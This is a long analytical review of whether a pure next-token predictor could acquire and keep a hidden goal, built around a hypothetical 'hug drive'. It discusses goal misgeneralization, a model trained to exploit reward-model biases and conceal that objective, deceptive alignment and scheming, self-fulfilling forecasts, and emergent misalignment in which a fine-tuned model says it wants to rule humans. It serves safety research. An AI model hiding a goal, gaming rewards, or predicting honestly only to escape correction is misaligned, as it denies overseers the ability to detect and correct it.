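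Sonnet 4.5's training included much more than next-token prediction, so the finding doesn't prove that prediction alone is enough, though it seems likely to be. The step could still fail if a network recognized reunions, funerals and winning goals separately, without one measure that covers them all, because a later circuit would then have nothing simple to maximize.

An ordinary predictor that measures affection in the text so far makes "hugged" more likely when the measure is high, because hugs tend to follow warm scenes. The hug-driven predictor, the only one of the two with a mesa-objective, would instead estimate how much affection each possible continuation would lead to and give extra probability to the one with the highest estimate.

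Training might produce a drive to make humans hug because many stories move toward reconciliation, so picking the continuation that brings the characters closer could be a decent way to guess what the author wrote. To confirm that a network worked like this, researchers would need to find several candidate continuations inside it and a score for each, then show that changing a score changes the choice. They have done roughly this for routes in Sokoban, but not for a language model.

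Anthropic found that representations of positive emotions correlate with the options Claude prefers, and that artificially strengthening them changes its preferences. So an emotion representation can influence a choice, at least in a model whose later training shaped its preferences. But the story has a serious weakness, because a direct link from warm scenes to warm words would usually predict text about as well. That link would also be simpler, and gradient descent could reach it more easily.

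**Agreeing with the training text.** A preference for affection might do little harm to predictions of love stories, but it would worsen predictions of divorce filings and war reports. Training would weaken the circuit behind the preference or teach the network to switch it off in such texts. In the second case, the drive could remain where hugs are likely or where training had never tested it. Researchers could look for it by comparing the model's probabilities for affectionate words with how often those words appear across many kinds of held-out text. A large excess would be easy to find, but its size also means that training would probably have removed it.

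If a user writes that she has quarreled with her brother, the hug-driven model might advise her to visit him because the circuit ranks that reply highest. One such answer would not prove that the model has this drive, since it is also sensible advice. It would be better evidence if the model advised one person to visit and another to hold a family dinner, and changed its advice when it learned that a visit would end in a fight.

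Even with the other steps in place, the drive might only concern hugs in text. In pretraining, no reader responds to the model's predictions, so nothing separates "the text describes a hug" from "somebody hugs somebody". This is the same problem as with the red doors, and the description of a hug is a much simpler target. A model with that target would put too many hugs into its stories and perhaps sign its messages "hugs", without choosing its words for their effect on anyone. To influence real people, the circuit would also have to use predictions about the reader. A model can learn from novels and letters how readers respond to words, but next-token training gives it no clear reason to use that knowledge when choosing its output.

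### What the drive would cost

Suppose that in some context "hug" is the true next word 10% of the time, but the drive makes the model say 20%, and the probabilities of all other words shrink in proportion. The expected extra loss is the KL divergence, measured in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones:

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) = −0.069 + 0.106 ≈ 0.037 nats

When "hug" comes next, the biased model's loss is 0.69 nats lower. When another word comes next, its loss is only 0.12 nats higher, but this case is nine times as common.

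Training will tend to remove this bias. The average gradient on the score for "hug" is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so gradient descent lowers the score until the model's probability reaches 10%. The bias shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller. At 11%, the extra loss is only about 0.0005 nats, one seventieth of what it is at 20%, and the gradient is a tenth as large.

The average cost also depends on how often the bias appears:

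| Where the model says 20% instead of 10% | Average extra loss per prediction |
|---|---|
| In every context | 0.037 nats |
| In one context per thousand | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ nats |
| In one context per million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ nats |
| Only outside the training distribution | 0 |

Training could still correct the bias, even though 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ nats would be too small to notice on a loss curve. A model trained on 45 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek's was, would encounter about 45 million of these one-in-a-million contexts, or roughly 100 per weight update. In each 100, the model predicts 20 hugs and the text has about 10, which is a fairly reliable signal. If some weights matter only in those contexts, gradients from other text won't oppose the correction. AdamW also enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are usually small, so these weights could still move at a reasonable speed.

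The bias is much harder to remove if the weights behind it also help with other predictions. The other 999,999 contexts then have far more influence over those weights, and changing them may raise the loss in those contexts. A small increase in average loss is therefore a reason to think a drive could survive, but how long it would survive depends on how many of its weights the rest of the network also uses.

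Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for reward in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in one corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals conflict, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average, even if it gets nothing whenever the goals conflict. So if training stops within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. With one conflict per million mazes, training would have to end less than a millionth below the best possible return to rule this out.

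The theorem shows that such a result is possible, but not how likely it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different objective would prevent it. Under this objective, an adversary picks the mazes in which the current policy falls furthest short of the best one, and the policy is trained to reduce that shortfall. If a mouse ignored cheese, the adversary would keep moving the cheese out of the corner. In their experiments, practical versions of this method resisted proxy goals better than ordinary training did, though not always. The method needs both situations in which the goals conflict and a reward that is correct in them.

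### Where gradient descent can correct it

Gradient descent can correct the hug drive only where the drive makes predictions worse on training text. In scenes like the one with the two sisters, where "hugged" is a good prediction, it may strengthen the circuit, because the circuit helped predict the word.

Training also gives no signal about situations that never come up. During pretraining, these include every conversation in which the model's own words would affect a living reader. More text of the same kind wouldn't help. Developers would have to add situations in which following the drive gives the wrong answer, which is difficult if they don't know that the drive exists. Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary robot that is trained to throw strawberries into a shiny metal bucket, but instead learns to throw red things at the brightest object. Training it at night near a streetlight would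 reveal the mistake about brightness, but its owners might not think to train it near a man with a large red nose, which would reveal the mistake about red things.

The drive can also change when its gradient is zero. Updates that improve other predictions can disturb weights it relies on, and AdamW slowly shrinks weights that nothing else maintains. Later reinforcement learning grades the model's own replies for the first time. Penalizing irrelevant affection would weaken the drive, while rewarding warm replies would strengthen it. Rewarding warmth seems a much easier way to make a model fond of hugs than next-token training. All of this assumes that the model behaves in training as it would elsewhere. Deceptive alignment, in which a network deliberately imitates the intended goal, would undermine that assumption.

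### Game-playing agents that pursued the wrong goal

Researchers have trained many systems that skillfully pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. They call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from cases where a system stops working.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) contains the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

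The researchers then tested whether the agent had learned to head for the wall that the coin always lay beside. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. A second network, trained together with the agent to estimate how much reward was still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Those estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the two networks had learned different proxies from the same reward.

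A success rate alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that lay in its path, and its small lead may have come from dying less often.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more reliably when 2% of training levels placed it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. This agrees with the calculation for the hug drive, since 2% is 20,000 times one in a million.

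A proxy needn't match the reward perfectly in training, however. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key could earn the agent a reward. When they reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

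These agents learned the wrong goals through ordinary training on a correct reward, although the researchers chose environments that left the goal ambiguous. They also state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. A network could run right and jump over obstacles by following learned rules, without any search.

### Which proxy an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues also ran a test much like the one with the red doors. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to get there, so color mattered more than shape.

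In a larger experiment, Brown and Young (2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*) found the opposite, that shape usually mattered more than color. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Given these conflicting results, whether an agent in the red-door maze would follow color or shape seems to depend on the details of the network and the images.

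The agents' choices fit a surprisingly consistent ranking, although nothing in training had required one. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs held out from the fitting. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If language models behave similarly, a preference from early training could persist through later training that never rewards it, but these agents were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes.

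### Goals that researchers put into language models

Most of the clearest results on language models involve goals that researchers deliberately trained into them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of getting high scores from reward models, the networks that rate answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 odd biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, leaving out examples of exploiting the other five.

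The model came to exploit the five as well, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. It also responded to preferences it had only just read about. After it read a made-up news article about reward models liking code blocks, it put a pointless code block into an answer about solar panels. It responded less to articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. These effects were much weaker without the invented documents.

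Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective, or "drive", if its behavior across many settings is consistent with pursuing that objective. Their definition doesn't require an internal search or a represented criterion, so the result doesn't establish that the model has a mesa-objective.

They had also trained the model to conceal the objective, and they asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the training data and succeeded, one of them in 90 minutes. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours.

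*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and found an internal feature that was active when the model quoted needless population figures, recommended films or added pointless decimals, and also when it read the invented documents. This suggests a shared mechanism, although activity alone doesn't show that the feature affects what the model writes. The behavior generalized to the held-out preferences when the model was trained by comparing better and worse answers, but not when it was trained only to imitate high-scoring ones.

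Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, built a language-model counterpart of the red-door maze. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations were consistent with both values, and the earlier documents determined which one each model learned.

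Such effects may not last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning training. That experiment used different documents and models, so it doesn't contradict the cheese result, but it does limit how far one can extend that result.

Reward can also select among behaviors that a model already has. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small Gemma model to respond as either Alice or Bob, about equally often. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused questions labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. Accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, though the two sets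 differed only in their labels. The model still had the ability to answer B questions, but it now almost always responded as Alice, who refused them.

In their mathematical model, if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common increases its lead while worse policies remain. A hug-driven policy that tied with an ordinary one would therefore increase its share relative to the ordinary policy only if it started out more common.

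### An unplanned habit in deployed models

The nearest real parallel to the hug drive is probably ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this unintended change to a reward that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality but tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

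The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions in those answers rose by nearly the same proportion during training, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and mentions rose further in that model.

This is a habit of wording, and there is no sign that the models chose their words to bring anything about. If developers banned the word "goblin", a model with a drive to get goblins mentioned might steer users into mentioning them.

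The case reveals a gap in the loss calculation. OpenAI found many goblins in the text it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it describes a loop in which models' outputs become training examples for further models. If the hug-driven predictor's writing became training text in the same way, "hug" would be the next word 20% of the time in that text. The bias would then add no loss, and gradient descent would teach it to the next model.

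## Whether a model trained only to predict would acquire and keep a goal

A drive toward hugs raises the loss on text where it distorts predictions, and training tends to remove it. The drive could last more easily if it seldom affected predictions in training. How likely that is depends partly on whether the drive would belong to the whole network or to one of the characters it writes. The same language model can write a novelist, a tax inspector and a matchmaker on one page.

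### Aims that belong to a character

On one view, often called the simulator view, a model trained only to predict has no aims of its own. To continue a story about a scheming heir, the network has to work out what the heir would do to get the inheritance, but it will just as readily write the heir's downfall if the preceding text makes that the likelier continuation. The name comes from comparing the network to a set of physical laws under which all sorts of characters can act.

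In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give Anthropic's version of this view and credit several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus. They call the characters personas. Pretraining teaches the network to simulate many personas, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. They think it is reasonable to discuss the Assistant's goals and beliefs as one would a fictional character's, without attributing them to the network.

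In one of their examples, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal. But writing about AI takeover often features an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips, so "making paperclips" is a likely continuation.

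A drive to bring about hugs could arise in the same way. If a story features a lonely robot that longs to see people embrace, a model that predicts the story well must have the robot steer conversations toward hugs, perhaps cleverly, but the drive lasts only until the story ends.

The Assistant could have such a trait too. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had never trained on examples of Pangolin doing so. Enough documents about an assistant that loves hugs might have a similar effect.

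A drive can still be harmful if it belongs to a character the model plays. If the model can send messages and use software, the character can act on its goal.

### A preference that stays when the character changes

The best reply to the simulator view is that something in the network has to determine which character appears and what happens next, and training could shape that part too. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior its personas explain, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no aims. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask.

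| View of the network | What a hug drive would be | What happens when the character changes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A trait of one character | The drive disappears |
| Narrative | A tendency for stories to end in reconciliation | Different characters keep ending up in each other's arms, though none of them planned it |
| Router | A habit of choosing whichever character is likely to bring about a hug | The drive works by changing the character |
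| Shoggoth | A preference of the network itself | Any character's words may serve it |

Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. The model could learn a router that switches characters whenever a user seems bored, which would keep users engaged even if none of the characters had that goal. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be simple compared with the characters, and its "goal" to be fairly predictable from the training.

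They also tested for preferences outside the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant will calculate a probability for two dice, and if it lands tails, the Assistant will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, including the result of the flip. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference appeared across many of the 50 versions they tried, which used different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin.

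A pure predictor should treat a fair coin as fair, and the base model did, typically giving each side about 50%. The preference therefore probably came from later training rather than next-token training. This result counts against the strictest operating-system view, but it doesn't establish a shoggoth, because the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text, or the model may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like.

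There is also evidence against a general agent behind the assistant persona. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a cat poem without the usual chat formatting, the model treated the request as a fragment of a data file and completed the file. They say that models used outside chats usually show no more sign of coherent goals than base models do.

Researchers could adapt the coin test to the hug drive by writing scenes in which a coin flip or the weather decides whether two people hug, varying the narrator, and comparing the model's probabilities with the true odds. A bias that appeared with every narrator would be hard to explain as one character's trait, but it wouldn't prove that the model was planning.

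### Whether a good predictor would contain a planner

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) accept much of the simulator view. They agree that people can steer a predictor toward many aims, and they think a language model may be best understood as a model of the world that predicts what text the world will produce. But they don't think good predictions prove that a network works this way. It might instead be an agent that tries to minimize its loss, or one that has an unrelated goal and predicts well for strategic reasons.

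They do reject some possibilities for very capable models, such as a network that pursues a stand-in for prediction, like grammatical sentences. They consider this plausible early in training, but expect more training to remove the difference between the stand-in and prediction because the prediction task is simple enough. More training would presumably also remove a hug drive that openly distorts the model's output.

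They are more concerned that gradient descent might repurpose the machinery a network uses to predict people who plan, so that it chooses the network's own outputs. They think this is especially likely in reinforcement learning. If developers reward helpful answers, the model might at first predict what a very helpful person would write. Training could then remove most of the model's representation of that person but keep the process that works out how to achieve a goal, because the model no longer has to predict anyone else.

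A predictor might also search for an algorithm to solve a problem in its text, then run the one it finds. That algorithm could have its own goal. Unlike an agent with good aims, a pure predictor would have no reason to avoid running something dangerous.

Marks and colleagues offer a good reply to the worry about repurposing. Once a network can simulate people with many different goals, adjusting one of those simulated people is an easy way to do well in later training, and it takes fewer changes than building a separate agent. They compare this to evolution, which made wings and flippers out of existing forelimbs. They acknowledge that later training could be long enough, or different enough from anything people do, that simulated people are no longer a good starting point, which would make their argument less reassuring.

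### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor can influence the world without having any preference about it. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* imagines a forecasting system that seems to be designed only for accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists the problems that result. The first is that forecasts shape events: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." Another is that the system nudges the world to become more predictable.

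Suppose depositors read a forecast about their bank. If it gives a 30% chance of failure, they stay calm and the bank fails 30% of the time. If it gives 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the expected loss is about 0.611 for the first and 0.056 for the second, because the panic makes the outcome more certain.

Whether training favors the panic depends on how it uses the score to update the weights. In ordinary supervised training, the gradient moves the forecast toward what happened and treats the outcome as fixed. Forecasts of 30% and 99% both match how often the bank then fails, so the average gradient is zero at each and training doesn't move the model from one to the other. If developers instead use accuracy as a reward and the model tries both forecasts, the policy gradient makes the 99% forecast more likely because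 it gets a higher reward, even though it does so by causing the bank to fail.

Repeated retraining can also cause drift without any such reward. Suppose a model predicts either A or B. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B otherwise. When it predicts B, B always happens. Each round, developers retrain the model to match the latest frequencies. If it starts by predicting A half the time, A happens 49.5% of the time, so the next version predicts A 49.5% of the time. After 69 rounds the figure is about 25%, and it keeps falling toward zero. The drift comes from the loop between the forecasts and the training data, not from the model searching for a forecast that will come true.

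A model trained once on fixed text has no such loop, so training doesn't reward it for considering the influence of its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training doesn't penalize it for this either, since the text contains no cases in which its prediction could have influenced the world but didn't. How the model behaves once people start acting on its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalizes. Its training text describes people who adjust their forecasts because others will react to them, and the model might reason the same way.

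In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that a predictor would by default treat itself like any other object. It might know that a certain machine makes forecasts without recognizing that it is that machine. One commenter replied that training favors simple networks, and that using the same machinery to make predictions and to model the predictor would be simpler than keeping two copies. Maxwell answered that using similar machinery need not make the network recognize itself. The commenter's argument gives a reason why self-modeling might emerge if the training text contains enough about the model, but it doesn't show that the model would then choose forecasts for their effects.

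Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the model to predict a world in which nobody reads its forecast. This removes the forecast's direct influence, but other AI systems might still predict what the forecast would have been and act on it. They therefore think it would be safer to ask about worlds without powerful AI systems.

A model can favor self-fulfilling forecasts without having a hug drive. Suppose two estranged brothers ask a model whether they will embrace at a wedding. A model that chooses the most reliable forecast would predict an embrace if the prediction made an embrace nearly certain, but it would predict a quarrel if that forecast were even more reliable. A model with a hug drive would predict an embrace even when this made its forecast less accurate.

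### Deceptive alignment

A model with a foreign goal could avoid the cost of a biased prediction by predicting honestly until training ends. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this deceptive alignment. The 2019 paper gives three conditions for it:

- The model's objective has to extend across weight updates, so that it cares about what happens after the current example.
- The model has to understand that a training process is selecting it, and know roughly what that process selects for.
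- The model has to expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training stops or because of something the model does.

Suppose a model has the goal of bringing about as many hugs as possible over the coming years. If it exaggerates the probability of "hug" during training, gradient descent will correct it, and the later model may no longer have that goal. Predicting accurately serves the goal better, because the goal may then survive until people use the model and its words can lead to real hugs.

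This would defeat a test that looks for too many affectionate words in held-out text, because the model would have no such bias in training. The same plan would work for almost any other long-term goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that during pretraining, a capable agent whose goal isn't prediction must either lose accuracy by pursuing its goal or predict well to survive training.

They think a model trained only to predict is less likely to meet the conditions than one trained to satisfy people. Next-token training scores each prediction immediately and gives the model no direct reason to care about the future, so gradient descent would have to take an extra step to produce a long-term goal. Knowing that it is in training also helps the model only a little in predicting most text. They still expect the model to gain this knowledge eventually, since it helps to predict documents about AI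 companies or text written by models.

The intended goal, predicting the next token, is also unusually simple. It adds very little to what a system that knows a great deal about the world already has to know, so a deceptive model would have little or no advantage in simplicity. Arguments for deceptive alignment often assume that the intended goal is hard to represent, as "satisfy human preferences" is even for such a system. In that case, a model might settle on a simpler goal first, and come to understand the training well enough to act as if it had the intended goal before training corrected the simpler one.

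However, a predictor also needs a rule for which text it is predicting. For example, it might predict what certain websites would have published in certain years, or consider every process that could have produced its data. Hubinger and colleagues compare this rule to a camera that turns the world into observations. A rule that also covers unfamiliar situations could be complicated, and a deceptive model could do without it by working out what to say from its goal. But the model would then need a way to recognize whether the world satisfied that goal. With a hug drive, it would need some account of what counts as a hug, whose hugs count and over what period.

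They conclude that pure prediction is the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, though not a trivial one. That seems right for pretraining alone. Later reinforcement learning could weaken each of their reasons, because it can reward multi-step plans, make it more useful for a model to understand its own situation, and replace prediction with a more complicated goal.

### Counting the possible goals

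Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* calls roughly this kind of deception "scheming" and discusses a counting argument for expecting it. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because many different goals give it a reason to do well in training. Since more goals are compatible with scheming, training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

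Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function can get those 992 right and give any answer to the others. Nearly all such functions are useless on new problems, yet the trained network got new problems right. Goldstein and colleagues did produce networks that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, by rewarding failure on held-out data, and found them close to the networks that ordinary training reaches.

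Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A standard example is the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until one specifies how the chord is chosen. For a network, the selection method is gradient descent, which doesn't draw goals from a list.

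Several readers replied in the comments that a sensible counting argument weights each possibility by its simplicity. This weighting explains why networks can learn addition, since the rule for adding is far simpler than most of the functions that fit the 992 problems. It doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended goal. Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability. A 10-bit intended goal then has about the same weight as 1,000 unintended goals of 20 bits each combined. If the unintended goals take only 15 bits each, together they outweigh the intended one by 31 to 1.

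This correction is sound, but it makes the argument depend mostly on how goals are weighted rather than how many there are, and nobody knows what weights gradient descent gives to different goals. It also makes the argument weakest for next-token training, where the intended goal may have about as short a description as any other.

One reader cited the CoinRun agents, which largely learned the intended goal once a few training levels had the coin in a random place, even though many odd rules would also have fit those levels and failed on others. Another reader answered that those agents could not scheme, whereas a model that can scheme could do well on any extra training example while keeping its own goal. Good performance on new test problems is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than against memorization, because a schemer would also answer them correctly.

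Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn a high reward, so unless there is a specific reason why training would avoid them all, the possibility should be taken seriously. He admits this is "not especially principled".

In his 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme. He considered scheming more likely because a variety of goals could motivate it, but less likely because it may not be a good way to gain power and the extra reasoning it requires may hurt performance in training. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

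Carlsmith's estimate and Belrose and Pope's aren't directly comparable, because only Carlsmith's assumes a goal-directed system. Neither is for a model trained only to predict. Belrose and Pope make a strong case against counting goals as if they were equally likely, but refuting one argument for scheming doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%. To support that figure, they also claim that gradient descent favors certain kinds of functions, such as those whose outputs change little when their inputs change. That preference would count against a schemer, which would have to change its behavior sharply on noticing that it had escaped supervision.

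### Machinery that does no work

A drive that never affects the model's predictions also has to persist through the rest of training. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a general engine for achieving goals with a separate slot for the goal. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that such flexibility is inefficient because the network has to keep information that might matter for some other goal but doesn't help with its present task, while specialized machinery can take shortcuts.

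The training algorithm can also erode unused weights. If AdamW's learning rate averages 0.0001 and its weight decay is 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by an average of one part in 100,000. Over 447,000 steps, the number in DeepSeek's run, an unused weight would shrink to about 1% of its original size. A hug drive that formed early and then went completely unused would probably not last.

The argument is much weaker if the drive uses the same parts of the network as something useful. A network needs to represent affection and plans to predict people, so training would maintain both. Only the connections that turn them into a preference would be unused, though these might form late in training or keep some minor use. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, kept early preferences through later training.

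A deceptive model's predictions depend on its goal. If it predicts accurately because this will lead to more hugs later, weakening the goal might make its predictions worse, and gradient descent would then tend to keep the goal. But a network that simply predicts can skip that reasoning and use the capacity for something else, so training might gradually replace the reasoning about hugs with direct prediction. It is unknown which effect would be stronger.

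Belrose and Pope also question whether an internal score would control what a system does, even if the score survived. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough candidates, they argue, the planner would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a scheme such as blackmailing the hospital's managers into canceling every operation. Similarly, a network that maximized an internal measure of affection might produce strange text full of endearments that no reader would act on. This depends on how accurate the measure is. The Sokoban network's internal scores guide its moves well, but only because training tested them against real levels, whereas next-token training never tests whether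 a sentence leads to a hug.

### Emergent misalignment: a change of character or a new goal

The clearest experiments on how narrow training changes a model's general character began with insecure code. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws for a user without mentioning them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that it wanted to harm or rule over humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

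The fine-tuning used the ordinary next-token loss, with no reward for causing harm. The flawed code alone can't explain the change, because the same kind of training doesn't make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code.

Marks and colleagues explain it as a change in what the network predicts about the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would write that answer. Suppose the model starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant, and each kind of character has a different chance of inserting a flaw when nobody has asked for one:

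| Assistant's character | Chance of inserting a flaw | Probability at the start | After one flawed answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 1% | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Careless | 20% | 9% | 51% | 36% |
| Malicious | 80% | 1% | 23% | 63% |

These figures are invented, but the calculation follows Bayes' rule. Real fine-tuning changes a model more gradually, but the example shows how a few kinds of bad answer could make a malicious character much more likely. If the user had asked for the flaw, all three characters might supply it equally often, and the probabilities would not change. Inoculation prompting would work for the same reason.

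Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the late 1870s and 1880s. A new hidden goal would give the network no obvious reason to say this, but the explanation also covers this result, since the answer fits a character from the nineteenth century.

Researchers have found signs of such characters inside models. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who identified a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Strengthening the feature increased misaligned behavior, and suppressing the feature reduced it. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so the fine-tuning seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned from text.

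Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activations that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters, and it exists even before models are trained to act as the Assistant. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant, and Anthropic reports that limiting this movement can stabilize the model's behavior.

The persona account treats fine-tuning as updating beliefs about a character. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning does nothing else, partly because some features appear only after it, though in one study these were less than 1% of the features. The account can also explain many results after the fact, but it doesn't by itself predict why cheating led to wide misbehavior in some of the reinforcement learning studies and to none in Yudelson and Ivanov's.

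Even so, emergent misalignment is much stronger evidence of a change in the character the model plays than of a persistent inner goal. The behavior depends on what the training examples imply about the speaker, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it by adjusting features that also represent people in ordinary text. A model that says in a fifth of its answers that it wants to rule the world isn't hiding that aim, and these experiments don't show it pursuing one plan across conversations. To establish a persistent goal, researchers would need to show that the model pursues the same outcome while writing different characters and changes its methods when the first ones fail.
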